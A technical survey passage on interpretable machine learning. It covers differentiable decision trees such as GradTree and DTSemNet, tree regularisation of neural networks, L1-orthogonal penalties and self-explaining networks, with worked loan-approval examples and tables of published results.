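The usual remedy, as Li and colleagues describe it, is to train a soft tree and harden it afterwards. But training fits the weights to a blend of leaves, and a single leaf can do much worse. In *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees*, Panda, Genest and Easwaran (2026) report how hardening affected adaptive neural trees, which have small networks at the nodes. On MNIST, accuracy did not fall. On SensIT, a dataset with 100 features, mean accuracy fell from 84.2 to 76.4 percent. On satellite images it fell from 88.2 to 83.7 percent, and the standard deviation between runs rose from 0.6 to 13.5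 points, so some of the hardened trees must have been very inaccurate.

A straight-through estimator keeps the test hard when the tree makes a prediction but treats it as smooth when computing the gradient. Suppose a feature is 0.4 above its threshold. The logistic function gives 0.60, which the tree rounds to 1. The gradient calculation skips the rounding and uses the slope of the logistic function, 0.24. By that slope, raising the threshold by 0.1 would lower the output by 0.024, but the output actually stays at 1 until the threshold has risen by 0.4, and then drops to 0. Gradient descent therefore improves a smooth function that differs from the tree that makes the predictions.

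The method can still find good trees. In *GradTree*, Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2023) used it to train hard trees that test one raw feature at a time. Each node holds a score and a separate threshold for every feature, and tests the feature with the highest score. Training needs the straight-through estimator both for choosing the feature and for the test itself.

Training all the nodes together avoids a weakness of greedy methods. In data on survival after a heart attack, CART, a standard greedy program, starts with the best single split, which is on a score for the motion of the heart wall. GradTree first splits on whether there is fluid around the heart, then uses a different wall-motion threshold for each group. Its average F1 score (a measure that penalises both missed and false detections) was 0.658, compared with 0.555 for CART. GradTree had the best score on 13 of 22 datasets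 with two classes, but CART had the best score on 8 of the 14 with more classes. On the two-class tasks, GradTree's trees had an average size of 54, compared with 67 for CART's. A later thesis, *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), extends the method to groups of trees, giving up some interpretability for performance.

*LEURN* (Aytekin, 2023) also uses only one-feature tests, but its final score is a weighted sum over all the tests, as in a linear model. The first layer compares every feature with a learned threshold, and a linear formula then uses the results to set the next layer's thresholds. On ten datasets with several classes, LEURN averaged 76.9 percent accuracy, one percentage point below the best of the 11 other methods.

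For one person whom the model predicted to earn over $50,000, a managerial job contributed +0.30 and years of education +0.20. The rule for capital gains contributed −0.09, even though it required only a value between about −1.4 million and 7.4 million, limits outside the range of the data. Aytekin considers it an advantage that people can see such oddities, and suggests that an expert check the explanations.

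Aytekin also found that, for this person, SHAP gave being from the US a value of −0.99, whereas LEURN's contribution was +0.12. Aytekin concluded that SHAP was wrong, but the comparison can't establish that, because the two values measure different things. SHAP measures a change from the average output. LEURN's contribution for the country leaves out the country's effect on which thresholds LEURN applies to the other features. LEURN's contributions add up exactly to the score, but only after Aytekin divides the constants equally among the rules, which is a choice about presentation.

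### An exact oblique tree in ReLU units

DTSemNet, a network by Panda and colleagues, avoids the straight-through estimator by representing a hard oblique tree exactly. For each test i, it computes the weighted sum I_i that the tree would compare with zero. It then passes I_i through two units, ReLU(I_i) and ReLU(−I_i). One is positive, the other is zero, and they add up to |I_i|.

Each leaf's score is a sum of these units. For each test i, the sum includes ReLU(I_i) if the leaf is on the "yes" side, ReLU(−I_i) if it is on the "no" side, and both if the test is not on the leaf's path. Training adjusts only the weights and constants of the tests.

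A tree for the lender might have these two tests:

A = 0.05 × debt ratio + 0.6 × late payments − 2.5
B = 0.1 × debt ratio − 0.05 × income − 0.7

If A is negative, the lender approves (leaf 1). If A is positive, the tree goes on to B, and the lender approves if B is negative (leaf 2) and declines if B is positive (leaf 3). The leaf scores are

leaf 1 = ReLU(−A) + ReLU(B) + ReLU(−B)
leaf 2 = ReLU(A) + ReLU(−B)
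leaf 3 = ReLU(A) + ReLU(B)

For the applicant from the earlier examples, with an income of 60, and for two variations, they come to:

| Applicant | A | B | Leaf 1 | Leaf 2 | Leaf 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio 40, two late payments | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | **1.0** |
| Debt ratio 30, two late payments | 0.2 | −0.7 | 0.7 | **0.9** | 0.2 |
| Debt ratio 40, no late payments | −0.5 | 0.3 | **0.8** | 0.0 | 0.3 |

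In each row, the highest score belongs to the leaf the tree would reach. Panda and colleagues prove that this always holds, except for inputs exactly on a boundary. The leaf the tree reaches agrees with every test on its path, so its score is |A| + |B|, the largest total possible. Any other leaf disagrees with at least one test and loses a positive term. In the printed proof, they assume that it loses exactly one term. Leaf 2 in the last row loses two, but the conclusion still follows.

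For classification, the score of a class is the highest score among its leaves. The first applicant gets 0.7 for "approve" and 1.0 for "decline", so B would have to fall by the difference, 0.3, to change the decision. The scores vary smoothly enough with the weights for ordinary gradient descent on the cross-entropy to work. The resulting tree gives the same answer as the network for every input.

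Panda and colleagues compared DTSemNet with DGT, which trains oblique trees with straight-through estimators, with TAO, which improves an existing oblique tree a level at a time, and with CART's axis-aligned trees. Some of the accuracies, in percent:

| Dataset | Features | Height | DTSemNet | DGT | TAO | CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein | 357 | 4 | 68.60 | 67.80 | 68.41 | 57.53 |
| Connect4 | 126 | 8 | 82.03 | 79.52 | 81.21 | 74.03 |
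| MNIST | 780 | 8 | 96.16 | 94.00 | 95.05 | 85.59 |
| Letter | 16 | 10 | 89.19 | 86.13 | 87.41 | 70.13 |

The heights don't apply to CART, which had no fixed limit. DTSemNet equalled or beat the other methods on all 22 classification datasets, though its lead over DGT was often about a point. On MNIST it came within a point of Frosst and Hinton's best soft tree of the same depth, without being trained on a network's outputs.

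### Regression and control

When DTSemNet predicts a number, each leaf holds its own linear formula. Picking a single leaf again has no useful gradient, and in an earlier version Panda and colleagues used a straight-through estimator for this step. This caused two problems. Formulas at distant leaves influenced the updates to the tests, even though they had no effect on the prediction. Also, only the formula at the chosen leaf improved, so switching to another leaf looked worse than it would have been after some training. On CTSlice, a dataset with 384 features, only 8 leaves ended up with more than 180 examples each.

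The new version starts by blending the predictions of the k highest-scoring leaves, with k usually four, and reduces k to one during training. Suppose a lender wants to predict the loss on the first applicant's loan, and leaf 3 predicts $900 while leaf 2 predicts $500. With k = 2 and a temperature of 0.5, their scores of 1.0 and 0.7 give weights of 65 and 35 percent, so the prediction is about $758. Training on this example adjusts both leaves' formulas, and it adjusts the tests to favor the leaf that predicted better. On CTSlice, 20 leaves now had more than 180 examples, and the typical error fell from 1.45 to 1.09, compared with 5.78 for CART. This version had the lowest error, or tied for it, on 13 of 15 regression datasets.

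Panda and colleagues call the procedure approximation-free because, for each value of k, training improves the same function that produces the prediction. But once k reaches one, the tests no longer get a gradient, so training changes only the leaf formulas. The final tree predicts $900, but its tests come from a stage when the prediction was $758. The encoding of the tree is exact, but for regression the tests still come from training a softer model.

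In reinforcement learning, DTSemNet can learn a policy directly, with no network to copy. VIPER, one of the methods Panda and colleagues compared it with, extracts an axis-aligned tree from a trained network. Average rewards on four tasks were:

| Task | DTSemNet | Network | VIPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander, four actions | 252.5 | 245.0 | 86.7 |
| Finding and destroying units in a strategy game | 15.5 | 10.5 | 10.6 |
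| Lunar lander, continuous thrust | 282.5 | 276.1 | – |
| Two-legged walking robot | 325.4 | 315.3 | – |

The last two tasks need smoothly varying forces, which the formulas at the leaves can supply. The table shows that a policy can be a tree from the start without doing worse than a network with about as many parameters. It does not compare the trees with the best possible networks.

### When an oblique tree stops being readable

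A tree can be interpretable on a small problem even if every test uses all the features. Yang and colleagues regard such trees as uninterpretable, and Marton and colleagues cite the view that people cannot grasp an explanation with more than three dimensions at once. But on Balance Scale, a dataset with four features, DTSemNet did best with a tree of height 2, which has at most three tests. It was 90.2 percent accurate, compared with 74.9 percent for CART's tree of height 4. Each of its predictions takes eight multiplications, so a person can check it by hand.

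The lunar lander's tree has a height of 5 and eight inputs, so a single decision involves 40 weights. An engineer could still work through one decision by hand. Describing the tree's general behaviour is much harder, because an input may push one test towards "yes" and the next towards "no", so its effect depends on the path. In a linear classifier, a feature has the same coefficient for every case.

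For MNIST, one path contains 6,240 weights, about as many as in Frosst and Hinton's tree, and hard branches don't reduce that number. Panda and colleagues consider DTSemNet unsuitable for images because trees need too many leaves to handle complex shapes. But a tree with few leaves can still be hard to read. Their tree for PDBBind, a dataset with 2,052 features, has four leaves, and one prediction uses two tests and a leaf formula that together contain 6,156 weights. To be readable, an oblique tree needs few features in each test as well as few tests. Marton and colleagues mention earlier work that trained oblique trees to be sparse in both respects.

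## Training a network so that a small tree describes it, from 2017

Wu and colleagues train a network with a penalty called tree regularisation. They fit a separate decision tree to the network's predictions, and the penalty grows with the length of the tree's paths.

### Average path length

Wu and colleagues compute the penalty for a network with weights W by first running the network on the training examples and recording its yes-or-no predictions. They grow an axis-aligned tree to reproduce those predictions, then remove any branches that don't help on separate validation examples. The penalty, Ω(W), is the tree's average path length, which is the mean number of tests an example goes through before it reaches a leaf.

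Suppose the lender's tree first asks whether an applicant has more than one late payment, and approves everyone who doesn't. If 70 percent of applicants get their answer there and the other 30 percent go through one more test, the average path length is

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3

Training then minimises

Σ_n loss(y_n, ŷ_n) + λ Ω(W)

where y_n is the true label of example n and ŷ_n is the network's prediction.

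Wu and colleagues chose average path length over the number of nodes because it measures the steps needed to follow a typical prediction. A node count would penalise a tree with short paths for most cases and a long branch for a few unusual ones. However, complicated rules for small groups hardly affect average path length. If 1 percent of applicants needed 20 tests each, they would add only 0.2 to the average.

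### A second network to supply the gradient

Gradient descent can't use Ω directly. A tiny change in the weights usually doesn't flip any of the network's yes-or-no predictions, so the tree and its path length stay the same. When a prediction does flip, the tree may change shape and its path length may jump. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, as it is for a hard test.

Wu and colleagues get around this with a second, much smaller network. Its input is the complete list of the main network's weights, and its output is an estimate of the average path length, Ω̂(W). They call it a surrogate too, but "estimator" avoids confusion with the tree. Its output varies smoothly with W, so training can replace Ω with Ω̂ and follow the gradient of the estimate. The estimator learns from J pairs, each consisting of a set of weights W_j and the true path length for those weights, by minimising

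Σ_j (Ω(W_j) − Ω̂(W_j))² + ε‖ξ‖²

where ξ stands for the estimator's own weights and ε sets the strength of an L2 penalty on them.

Predicting path length from a network's weights is hard to learn from few examples, and each training step of the main network supplies only one pair of weights and path length. The largest network in Wu and colleagues' experiments, trained on HIV patients' records, has 54,700 weights, and for real data the researchers typically used 100 pairs. To supplement the pairs from training, they drew weights at random and computed the true path length for each draw. They also trained several networks without the penalty, from different random starts, and added those weights to the collection. As the main network changed, they discarded old pairs and retrained the estimator on recent ones. An estimator with 100 hidden units instead of 25 predicted path lengths extremely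 well for a few iterations and then quickly became inaccurate.

### Two artificial tasks

In the first experiment, the data are 500 points in a square, and the positive class lies above a parabola. Wu and colleagues flipped 10 percent of the labels near the boundary and used a network with 210 hidden neurons, far more than the task needs, so that it would overfit without a penalty. Strong L1 and L2 penalties turned the curved boundary into a nearly straight line, which classified the points poorly. Strong tree regularisation turned it into a few horizontal and vertical segments that still followed the parabola roughly. When the average path length was below 5, the tree-regularised networks had a higher AUC than the others. (The AUC, or area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5.)

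The second task uses 100 sequences of 50 time steps, with 14 on-off features at each step. A hidden process that moves among five states generates the first seven features, and the other seven are noise. The label is 1 when the process is in its first state and the first feature is on. The network is recurrent, so it reads the steps in order and carries forward a summary of the earlier ones. The tree receives only the features of the current step.

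Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, show the tree for a strongly regularised network. The tree outputs 1 if the first and fourth features are on and the fifth is off. Of the 5,000 steps, 2,546 reach a leaf after one test, 1,744 after two and 710 after three, for an average path length of 1.63. The network makes the same prediction for every step that reaches a given leaf, so the tree reproduces the network's predictions exactly on the training data.

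The tree only approximates the true process, although Wu and colleagues write that the tree recovers it. In their table of probabilities, the fourth feature is never on outside the first two states and the fifth is never on in the first, so testing both is a way to guess the state. But the fourth feature is off half the time in the first state, so the rule misses about half of the steps whose label is 1. It also gives some false alarms in the second state. The small tree describes its network accurately, but stronger regularisation made the network a less accurate model of the data. In one series with 20 units, the AUC was 0.948 at an average path length of 26.8 and 0.828 at 3.4.

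The result also depended somewhat on the random starting weights. In ten runs with a strong penalty, seven produced exactly this tree and two added tests on noise features. The tenth tree, as drawn, begins with a noise feature and never tests the first feature, though Wu and colleagues describe all three exceptions as similar to the common tree. With a weak penalty, the trees varied widely in size and shape.

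### Sepsis, HIV and speech

Wu and colleagues then trained recurrent networks on three real datasets. The sepsis dataset has hourly records of 35 vital signs and laboratory results for 11,786 intensive-care patients, with five outcomes to predict, including death and the need for a ventilator. The HIV dataset covers 53,236 patients, with 40 features per visit and 15 outcomes to predict. For the speech dataset, TIMIT, the task is to detect stop sounds such as "b" and "g" from 26 acoustic measurements.

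The speech results show the whole range of the trade-off:

| Model | AUC | Average path length |
|---|---|---|
| Network without the penalty | 0.962 | 69.0 |
| Tree-regularised network, λ = 10 | 0.929 | 46.7 |
| Tree-regularised network, λ = 500 | 0.900 | 28.4 |
| Tree-regularised network, λ = 700 | 0.863 | 25.1 |
| Tree-regularised network, λ = 1,000 | 0.708 | 17.2 |
| Tree-regularised network, λ = 7,000 | 0.509 | 9.0 |
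| Decision tree grown on the labels | 0.867 | 59.2 |

At λ = 500, the network has a higher AUC than the stand-alone tree, with less than half the path length. Networks with L1 or L2 penalties had AUCs 0.05 to 0.1 lower at path lengths of 20 to 30. But Wu and colleagues treat about 25 tests as the most a person can follow by hand. At that length, the network no longer has a higher AUC than the large stand-alone tree, and at shorter lengths its performance falls sharply.

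For sepsis, the five trees at λ = 2,000 had a combined average path length of 48, compared with 76 for stand-alone trees. The network had a higher AUC than the stand-alone trees for all five outcomes except ventilation, where its AUC was 0.834 and the tree's was 0.851. At λ = 8,000, the network's AUC was close to chance for all five. The gains over stand-alone trees were larger for HIV. At λ = 300, the network's AUC was 0.818 for mortality, compared with 0.760 for a stand-alone tree, and 0.726 for a dangerously low count of CD4 immune cells, compared with 0.594.

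In all these comparisons the AUC belongs to the network and the path length to the tree that imitates it. A doctor who works through the tree by hand gets the tree's answer, which may be different. The final trees matched their networks on 81 to 93 percent of test examples:

| Outcome | Fidelity (%) |
|---|---|
| Sepsis: death in hospital | 81 |
| Sepsis: ventilation | 90 |
| Sepsis: maximum dose of vasopressors | 93 |
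| HIV: CD4 count below 200 | 84 |
| HIV: onset of AIDS | 93 |
| Speech: stop sounds | 85 |

Some of these figures are weak evidence that the trees copy the networks, because the networks gave one answer nearly all the time. In the tree that Wu and colleagues print for the maximum dose of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, the network's prediction was the same for 99,243 of 100,852 patient-hours. A tree with no tests would have agreed with that network 98 percent of the time. The 93 percent in the table comes from a smaller network, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but 93 percent is not impressive here. For death in hospital, the more common prediction covered only 65 percent of the hours, so a fidelity of 81 percent reflects some real agreement.

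Wu and colleagues want the network to be free to depart from the tree on examples that a small tree would get wrong, so they don't aim for perfect fidelity. If this works, the tree will describe the network least reliably in the difficult cases, where a doctor may most want an explanation.

A sepsis specialist who reviewed the trees found the one for ventilation sensible because it tested measures of breathing, such as respiration rate and blood oxygen. The tree for death in hospital was stranger, giving a high risk to some young patients without organ failure and a low risk to some with it. This led to hypotheses about variables missing from the data. But because the tree's fidelity to the network was 81 percent, an odd branch might be a fault of the tree rather than the network.

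Wu and colleagues also trained the network jointly with a hidden Markov model, which sorts time steps into a fixed number of states, so that the network only had to correct that model's errors. For ventilation, this combination reached an AUC of 0.88 with an average path length of 28, while the network alone needed 60. But the tree describes only the correction, so a reader would still have to understand the hidden Markov model, which had as many as 50 states in these experiments.

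### A separate tree for each region

In *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) divide the inputs into regions, such as surgical and non-surgical patients, before training. They train a single network and fit a separate tree to its predictions in each region, because doctors in intensive care don't expect one set of rules to suit every patient.

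Adding up the regions' path lengths turned out to be a poor penalty. Suppose the average path length is 1 in one region and 6 in another. Reducing the first to 0 lowers the sum as much as reducing the second to 5, so training may remove the only test in the simple region and give everyone there the same answer. Wu and colleagues instead penalise the region with the longest average path:

Ω(W) = max_r Ω_r(W)

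where Ω_r is the average path length in region r. The simple region now costs nothing. But only one region at a time was under pressure, and regions took turns growing more complex while training worked on another. Training took about 900 passes through the data, nine times as many as with other penalties.

They solved this with SparseMax, a function that spreads the penalty over only the few most complex regions. For path lengths of 6, 5.6 and 1, it gives weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The more familiar softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, and in their experiments it oversimplified the easy regions, as the sum had.

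Each region needs its own estimator, which exposed weaknesses in the original method. Wu and colleagues report that even a single estimator had been very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and that repeated runs often gave different results, "making tree regularization unreliable". Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in a preprint of *Optimizing for Interpretability*, add that the random weights and restarts used in 2017 had "introduced more noise than signal". They instead created new sets of weights by mixing recent ones in random proportions, which cut the estimators' mean squared error from 0.069 to 0.015. Much of the remaining trouble came from the tree-growing program, which considered a random selection of features at each split and so could return different trees for the same network. In a separate comparison, fixing the program's random seed cut the error from 0.116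 to 0.024. They also tried gradient-free methods, but these were either far too slow or got stuck.

An artificial task shows what regions can add. The true boundary consists of five rectangles side by side, some shifted up and some down, and the training data are 250 points with some wrong labels:

| Penalty | Test accuracy (%) | Average path length per region |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0 | 17.9 |
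| L2 | 85.5 | 16.1 |
| One tree for all inputs | 84.5 | 6.3 |
| Regional, sum of path lengths | 91.7 | 10.1 |
| Regional, SparseMax | 93.1 | 8.2 |

The regional versions had an advantage because their regions matched the five rectangles and so showed where the rule changes. Wu and colleagues had no such information for four standard datasets, so they let a clustering program define five regions. Regional penalties still gave the best F1 scores at short path lengths. But these regions are less useful to a reader, who must work out which cluster a case belongs to before using one of the trees. Wu and colleagues call it essential that people can understand the regions.

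For intensive care, they used regions doctors had suggested, based on a score of organ failure or on the type of ward. For HIV, they grouped patients by the state of their immune system. Fidelity averaged about 90 percent on both. One intensive-care doctor noticed that the trees for sedation and ventilation were similar and proposed new regions that took ventilation into account. An HIV specialist compared the regularised network's tree for a high-risk group with a tree grown directly on that group's data, and preferred the network's because it used more genetic information about the virus. This preference shows that one expert found the tree plausible, but not that the tree is faithful to the network.

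### L1-orthogonal regularisation

Li and colleagues criticise tree regularisation for long training times and cumbersome tuning. The method also limits the size of the main network, because the estimator takes every weight of that network as input. Wu and colleagues used networks of up to hundreds of units, which they considered sufficient for many medical problems.

Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, do without the estimator. Their penalty is a formula in the weights themselves, so gradient descent can use it directly, and they grow a tree only once, after training. For a network whose layers have weight matrices W_l, with one column of weights per neuron, the penalty is

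λ₁ Σ_l ‖W_l‖₁ + λ_orth Σ_l ‖W_lᵀW_l − I‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of all the entries and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first term is an ordinary L1 penalty. If it leaves a neuron in the first layer with only one non-zero weight, the neuron responds to a single raw feature and its boundary is parallel to an axis, like a test in an axis-aligned tree. The second term is smallest when every neuron's list of weights has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others in its layer, which discourages neurons from duplicating each other.

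Two neurons that take income and debt ratio as inputs show why both terms are necessary:

| Weights of neuron 1 | Weights of neuron 2 | L1 term | Orthogonal term |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) | 2.8 | 0 |

The L1 term has the same value for the first pair and the second, in which both neurons respond to income and neither to the debt ratio. The third pair has diagonal boundaries, but the orthogonal term has the same value for it as for the first. Only the first pair does well on both terms. The link to raw features is less direct in later layers, where the weights multiply the outputs of other neurons.

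Schaaf and colleagues compared the two methods on the parabola and seven real datasets. Tree regularisation was clearly better on the parabola, which suits L1-orthogonal regularisation poorly. With only two features, at most two of the 100 first-layer neurons can be perpendicular to each other, and the boundary isn't parallel to an axis. On the real data, L1-orthogonal regularisation generally gave the best combination of AUC and path length, though its lead over plain L1 was small on some datasets. Tree regularisation produced usable results on only three of the eight datasets. On the others, raising λ did not reliably shorten the paths. Schaaf and colleagues suggest this may be because the two networks have so many adjustable parameters.

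Where both methods worked, tree regularisation took about 30 to 70 times as long as the other method. On the parabola, it took 2,842 seconds and the other method took 43. Wu and colleagues had reported that it took less than twice as long as training with an L2 penalty, but that was for a recurrent network on long speech recordings, which is slow to train in any case. On their intensive-care data, one pass with an L2 penalty took 2.4 seconds. Collecting path lengths and retraining the estimator took another 27 seconds for a single tree and 46 for five regions, although this doesn't have to happen on every pass.

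The trees from L1-orthogonal networks had fidelities of 90 to 99 percent. Trees from networks trained without any penalty were often nearly as close:

| Dataset | Fidelity without penalty (%) | Fidelity with L1-orthogonal penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital readmission of diabetes patients | 81 | 92 |
| Survival on the Titanic | 89 | 94 |
| Pima diabetes diagnosis | 86 | 90 |
| Income above $50,000 | 94 | 95 |
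| Poisonous mushrooms | 98 | 98 |

The penalty also helps by shortening the tree's paths, but it can make them too short. One mushroom tree tested only whether the mushroom had no odour, and its network had an AUC of 0.88. Schaaf and colleagues could learn hardly anything about the model from this tree, and preferred one with an average path length of 6.1.

They also retrained each network ten times from different starting weights and checked how often all ten trees gave a test example the same class. For hospital readmissions, trees with an average path length of 16 had 98 percent fidelity to their own networks, but all ten agreed on only 59 percent of patients. A hospital could therefore have a tree that accurately describes its network, yet get different answers for many patients after retraining.

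### Later uses

*An Interpretable Power System Transient Stability Assessment Method with Expert Guiding Neural-Regression-Tree* (2024) applies tree regularisation to a network that assesses whether a power grid will remain stable after a disturbance. The tree uses nonlinear formulas based on expert knowledge. It imitated the network better than a linear tree did, but a large gap in performance remained, so the network's training also penalises the tree's average depth. The depth estimator was again the weak point because its early training pairs come from a network that has not yet learned the task, and the paper warns of severe overfitting and inaccurate estimates.

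In 2021, Wu and colleagues extended their method to images of handwritten digits and clothing. They considered a tree of single-pixel tests impossible to work through by hand, so they fitted the trees to rectangular patches of the image.

*Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) plans bridge maintenance with a policy that is a soft tree from the start. During training, an L1 penalty on the tree itself pushes many of the weights in its tests towards zero. Freezing the trained tree turns it into a hard oblique tree. A test with only one sizeable weight left becomes an ordinary axis-aligned test, and a test with none can be removed. The simplified tree chooses the maintenance actions itself. Training does not use the path length, so the method needs no estimator for it.

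## Self-explaining networks with input-dependent coefficients, from 2018

A small tree fitted to a network can give a different output from the network for a given patient. If the network itself calculates its output with a linear formula, the formula always gives the same result as the network, even if the network computes new coefficients for each patient. Statisticians had linear models with varying coefficients well before deep learning, though those coefficients followed much simpler rules.

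### Varying-coefficient models

Fan and Zhang, writing in 1999, credit Cleveland, Grosse and Shyu (1991) and Hastie and Tibshirani (1993) with developing the potential of varying-coefficient models. These have the form

Y = a₁(U)·X₁ + … + a_p(U)·X_p + noise

where each coefficient a_j is a smooth function of another variable U, such as time. For the lender, U might be the unemployment rate. The coefficient on late payments could be 0.6 when unemployment is 4 percent and 0.3 when it is 10 percent, because in a recession many reliable people miss payments. On any given day, the same coefficients apply to every applicant, and the lender can plot how each one changes with unemployment.

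Smoothness also makes it possible to estimate the coefficients. One applicant doesn't provide enough data to estimate three coefficients, and *Context-Adaptive Inference* describes estimating separate parameters for each case as ill-posed unless some structure links the cases. Here, the cases are linked because applicants at similar unemployment rates have similar coefficients.

The coefficients can also depend on the features they multiply. *A tree-based varying coefficient model* (2024) attributes this version to Richman and Wüthrich. It is more flexible but harder to interpret. If the coefficient on late payments depends on income, debt ratio and late payments together, a simple graph can't show it. Another late payment also changes the coefficient, so the coefficient alone no longer gives the effect of that payment.

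### Contextual explanation networks

Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing (2017), in *Contextual Explanation Networks*, avoid this complication by dividing the inputs into two groups. A deep network reads the context c, which can be an image or a text, and produces the coefficients. The resulting linear model then multiplies a separate set of readable features x, which they call attributes:

score = w(c)·x + b(c)

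The network builds the formula for each case by mixing sparse linear models from a shared dictionary, which keeps it from producing an unrelated formula every time. The mixing weights are never negative and add up to one. If one model has a coefficient of 0.6 on late payments and another has 0.2, weights of 75 and 25 percent give a coefficient of 0.5. A reader can inspect the whole dictionary as well as the mixture for one case.

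In one experiment, the network predicted whether clusters of households in Uganda were poor. Satellite images were the context, and 65 variables from a living-standards survey were the attributes. The dictionary had 16 formulas, but the network tended to use only two, one mostly for urban areas and the other for rural ones. These two gave very different weights to features such as the reliability of the water source. On the 142 test clusters, the network was 81.5 percent accurate, compared with 75.7 percent for a logistic regression on the survey variables, a difference of about eight clusters.

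Al-Shedivat and colleagues also identify a way such a network can fail. If the images alone reveal that a household is poor, the network can pick a formula that outputs "poor" whatever the survey answers are. It needs only one such formula per class. The coefficients would then look like reasons for the decision even though the survey answers had no effect on it.

Al-Shedivat and colleagues' remedy is a penalty that favours high conditional entropy, so that knowing which formula the network chose leaves the answer uncertain. In Uganda, the entropies for the two formulas were about 77 and 72 percent, which they considered high enough to trust the formulas. If these are percentages of the maximum for a yes-or-no question, they correspond to splits of roughly 78 to 22 and 80 to 20. In that case, someone who knew only which formula the network had chosen could guess correctly almost as often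 as the network did. They also prove a lower bound on how much the attributes contribute to accuracy, but for yes-or-no outcomes that bound is never above zero.

Another experiment compared the networks with LIME on handwritten digits and film reviews. As the researchers added noise to the attributes, their own networks made more errors, as expected if they use the attributes. The researchers also used LIME to explain ordinary networks in terms of the noisy attributes, which those networks had never received. LIME's linear models still matched the ordinary networks almost perfectly, so a close fit was not evidence that the attributes had influenced the predictions.

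### From a linear model to a self-explaining network

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, drop the division between context and attributes. They start from linear regression and make it more flexible while trying to preserve the properties that they think make it interpretable. Its features are measurements, each coefficient gives the influence of one feature, and the contributions add up.

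First, they let every coefficient depend on the whole input:

f(x) = θ(x)·x

Here θ(x) is the output of a deep network, and the formula omits the constant for brevity. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola note that, without further constraints, the model is nearly as powerful as any deep network and no more interpretable. They therefore want θ to change slowly, so that the model behaves like a fixed linear model around each input.

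Next, they replace the raw features with a small number of concepts, h₁(x) to h_k(x):

f(x) = θ(x)·h(x) = Σ_i θ_i(x) h_i(x)

Each concept is a number that indicates how strongly something, such as a diagonal stroke in a handwritten digit, is present in the input. A designer can define the concepts, for instance as distances to typical examples, or have another network learn them. If h(x) = x, the concepts are the raw features.

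Finally, they allow other ways of combining the contributions than adding them up:

f(x) = g(θ₁(x)h₁(x), …, θ_k(x)h_k(x))

A model of this form is self-explaining, by their definition, if it meets five conditions:

1. The function g is monotone and completely additively separable, so each contribution enters through its own term.
2. The output never falls when one of the contributions θ_i(x)h_i(x) rises.
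3. The coefficients are "locally difference bounded" by the concepts. Around every input x₀ there is a neighbourhood, and a number L, for which ‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖.
4. Each h_i(x) is an interpretable representation of x.
5. The number of concepts, k, is small.

The explanation of a prediction is the list of concepts with their values and coefficients. In the experiments, g is always a plain sum, which automatically meets the first two conditions. Under the definition, the designer judges whether the concepts are interpretable and few enough. The bound on the coefficients is weak, because L can be as large as necessary and can differ from one input to the next. When the concepts are raw features, any ReLU network that produces θ(x) satisfies this bound.

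### The stability penalty

A stronger requirement comes from asking what θ would be in a real linear model. If the coefficients were constants, f would be a linear function of the concepts z = h(x), and its gradient with respect to z would be θ. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola want this to hold approximately at every input, so that

θ(x) ≈ ∇_z f

This is hard to enforce directly, so they use the chain rule to express the condition in terms of the raw features. If f depended on x only through the concepts, its gradient would be

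∇_x f = (∇_z f)ᵀ J_h(x)

where J_h is the Jacobian of the concepts, the table of rates at which each concept changes with each raw feature. Putting θ(x) in place of ∇_z f gives the penalty

‖∇_x f(x) − θ(x)ᵀ J_h(x)‖

Software for training networks can compute every part of this. Training then minimises the classification loss plus λ times the penalty.

By the product rule, the gradient of Σ_i θ_i(x)h_i(x) is θ(x)ᵀJ_h(x) + Σ_i h_i(x)∇θ_i(x). The penalty is the size of the second term, which is the change in output that comes from changes in the coefficients.

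A model with one raw feature and θ(x) = x computes f(x) = x². At x = 3 the coefficient is 3, and the feature's contribution, 3 × 3, equals the output of 9 exactly. But a reader who takes the coefficient to be the effect of the feature would expect raising x to 3.1 to add 0.3 to the output, when it actually adds 0.61. The slope at x = 3 is 6, and half of it comes from the coefficient growing with x. The penalty is the gap between the slope and the coefficient, |6 − 3| = 3.

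If the formula also had a constant that could vary, a coefficient of 6 and a constant of −9 would give both the right output and the right slope. Without a constant, a one-feature model can avoid the penalty everywhere only if its graph is a straight line through the origin, perhaps with different slopes on the two sides of zero. A strong penalty can therefore reduce accuracy. It also doesn't prevent abrupt changes in the coefficient. A coefficient of −1 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones gives f(x) = |x|, which incurs no penalty except at zero.

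### What the 2018 experiments found

On MNIST, a self-explaining network with learned concepts was 99.11 percent accurate without the penalty and 98.7 percent accurate with the penalty at its strongest setting. On CIFAR-10 it reached 78.56 percent, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola considered on par for its size. That was low even then, as an ordinary network in Al-Shedivat and colleagues' experiments had reached 90.6 percent.

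On COMPAS, a set of criminal-justice records, the network used raw features to predict risk scores from a private company's algorithm. It was 82.02 percent accurate, compared with 78.54 percent for logistic regression. Letting the coefficients vary thus helped, but this comparison can't show how much accuracy an unrestricted network would have gained.

The main claim concerned stability. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, explain why it matters: people often assume that the explanation for one input also applies to similar ones. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measured it by searching near each input x for the x′ that maximises

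‖θ(x) − θ(x′)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

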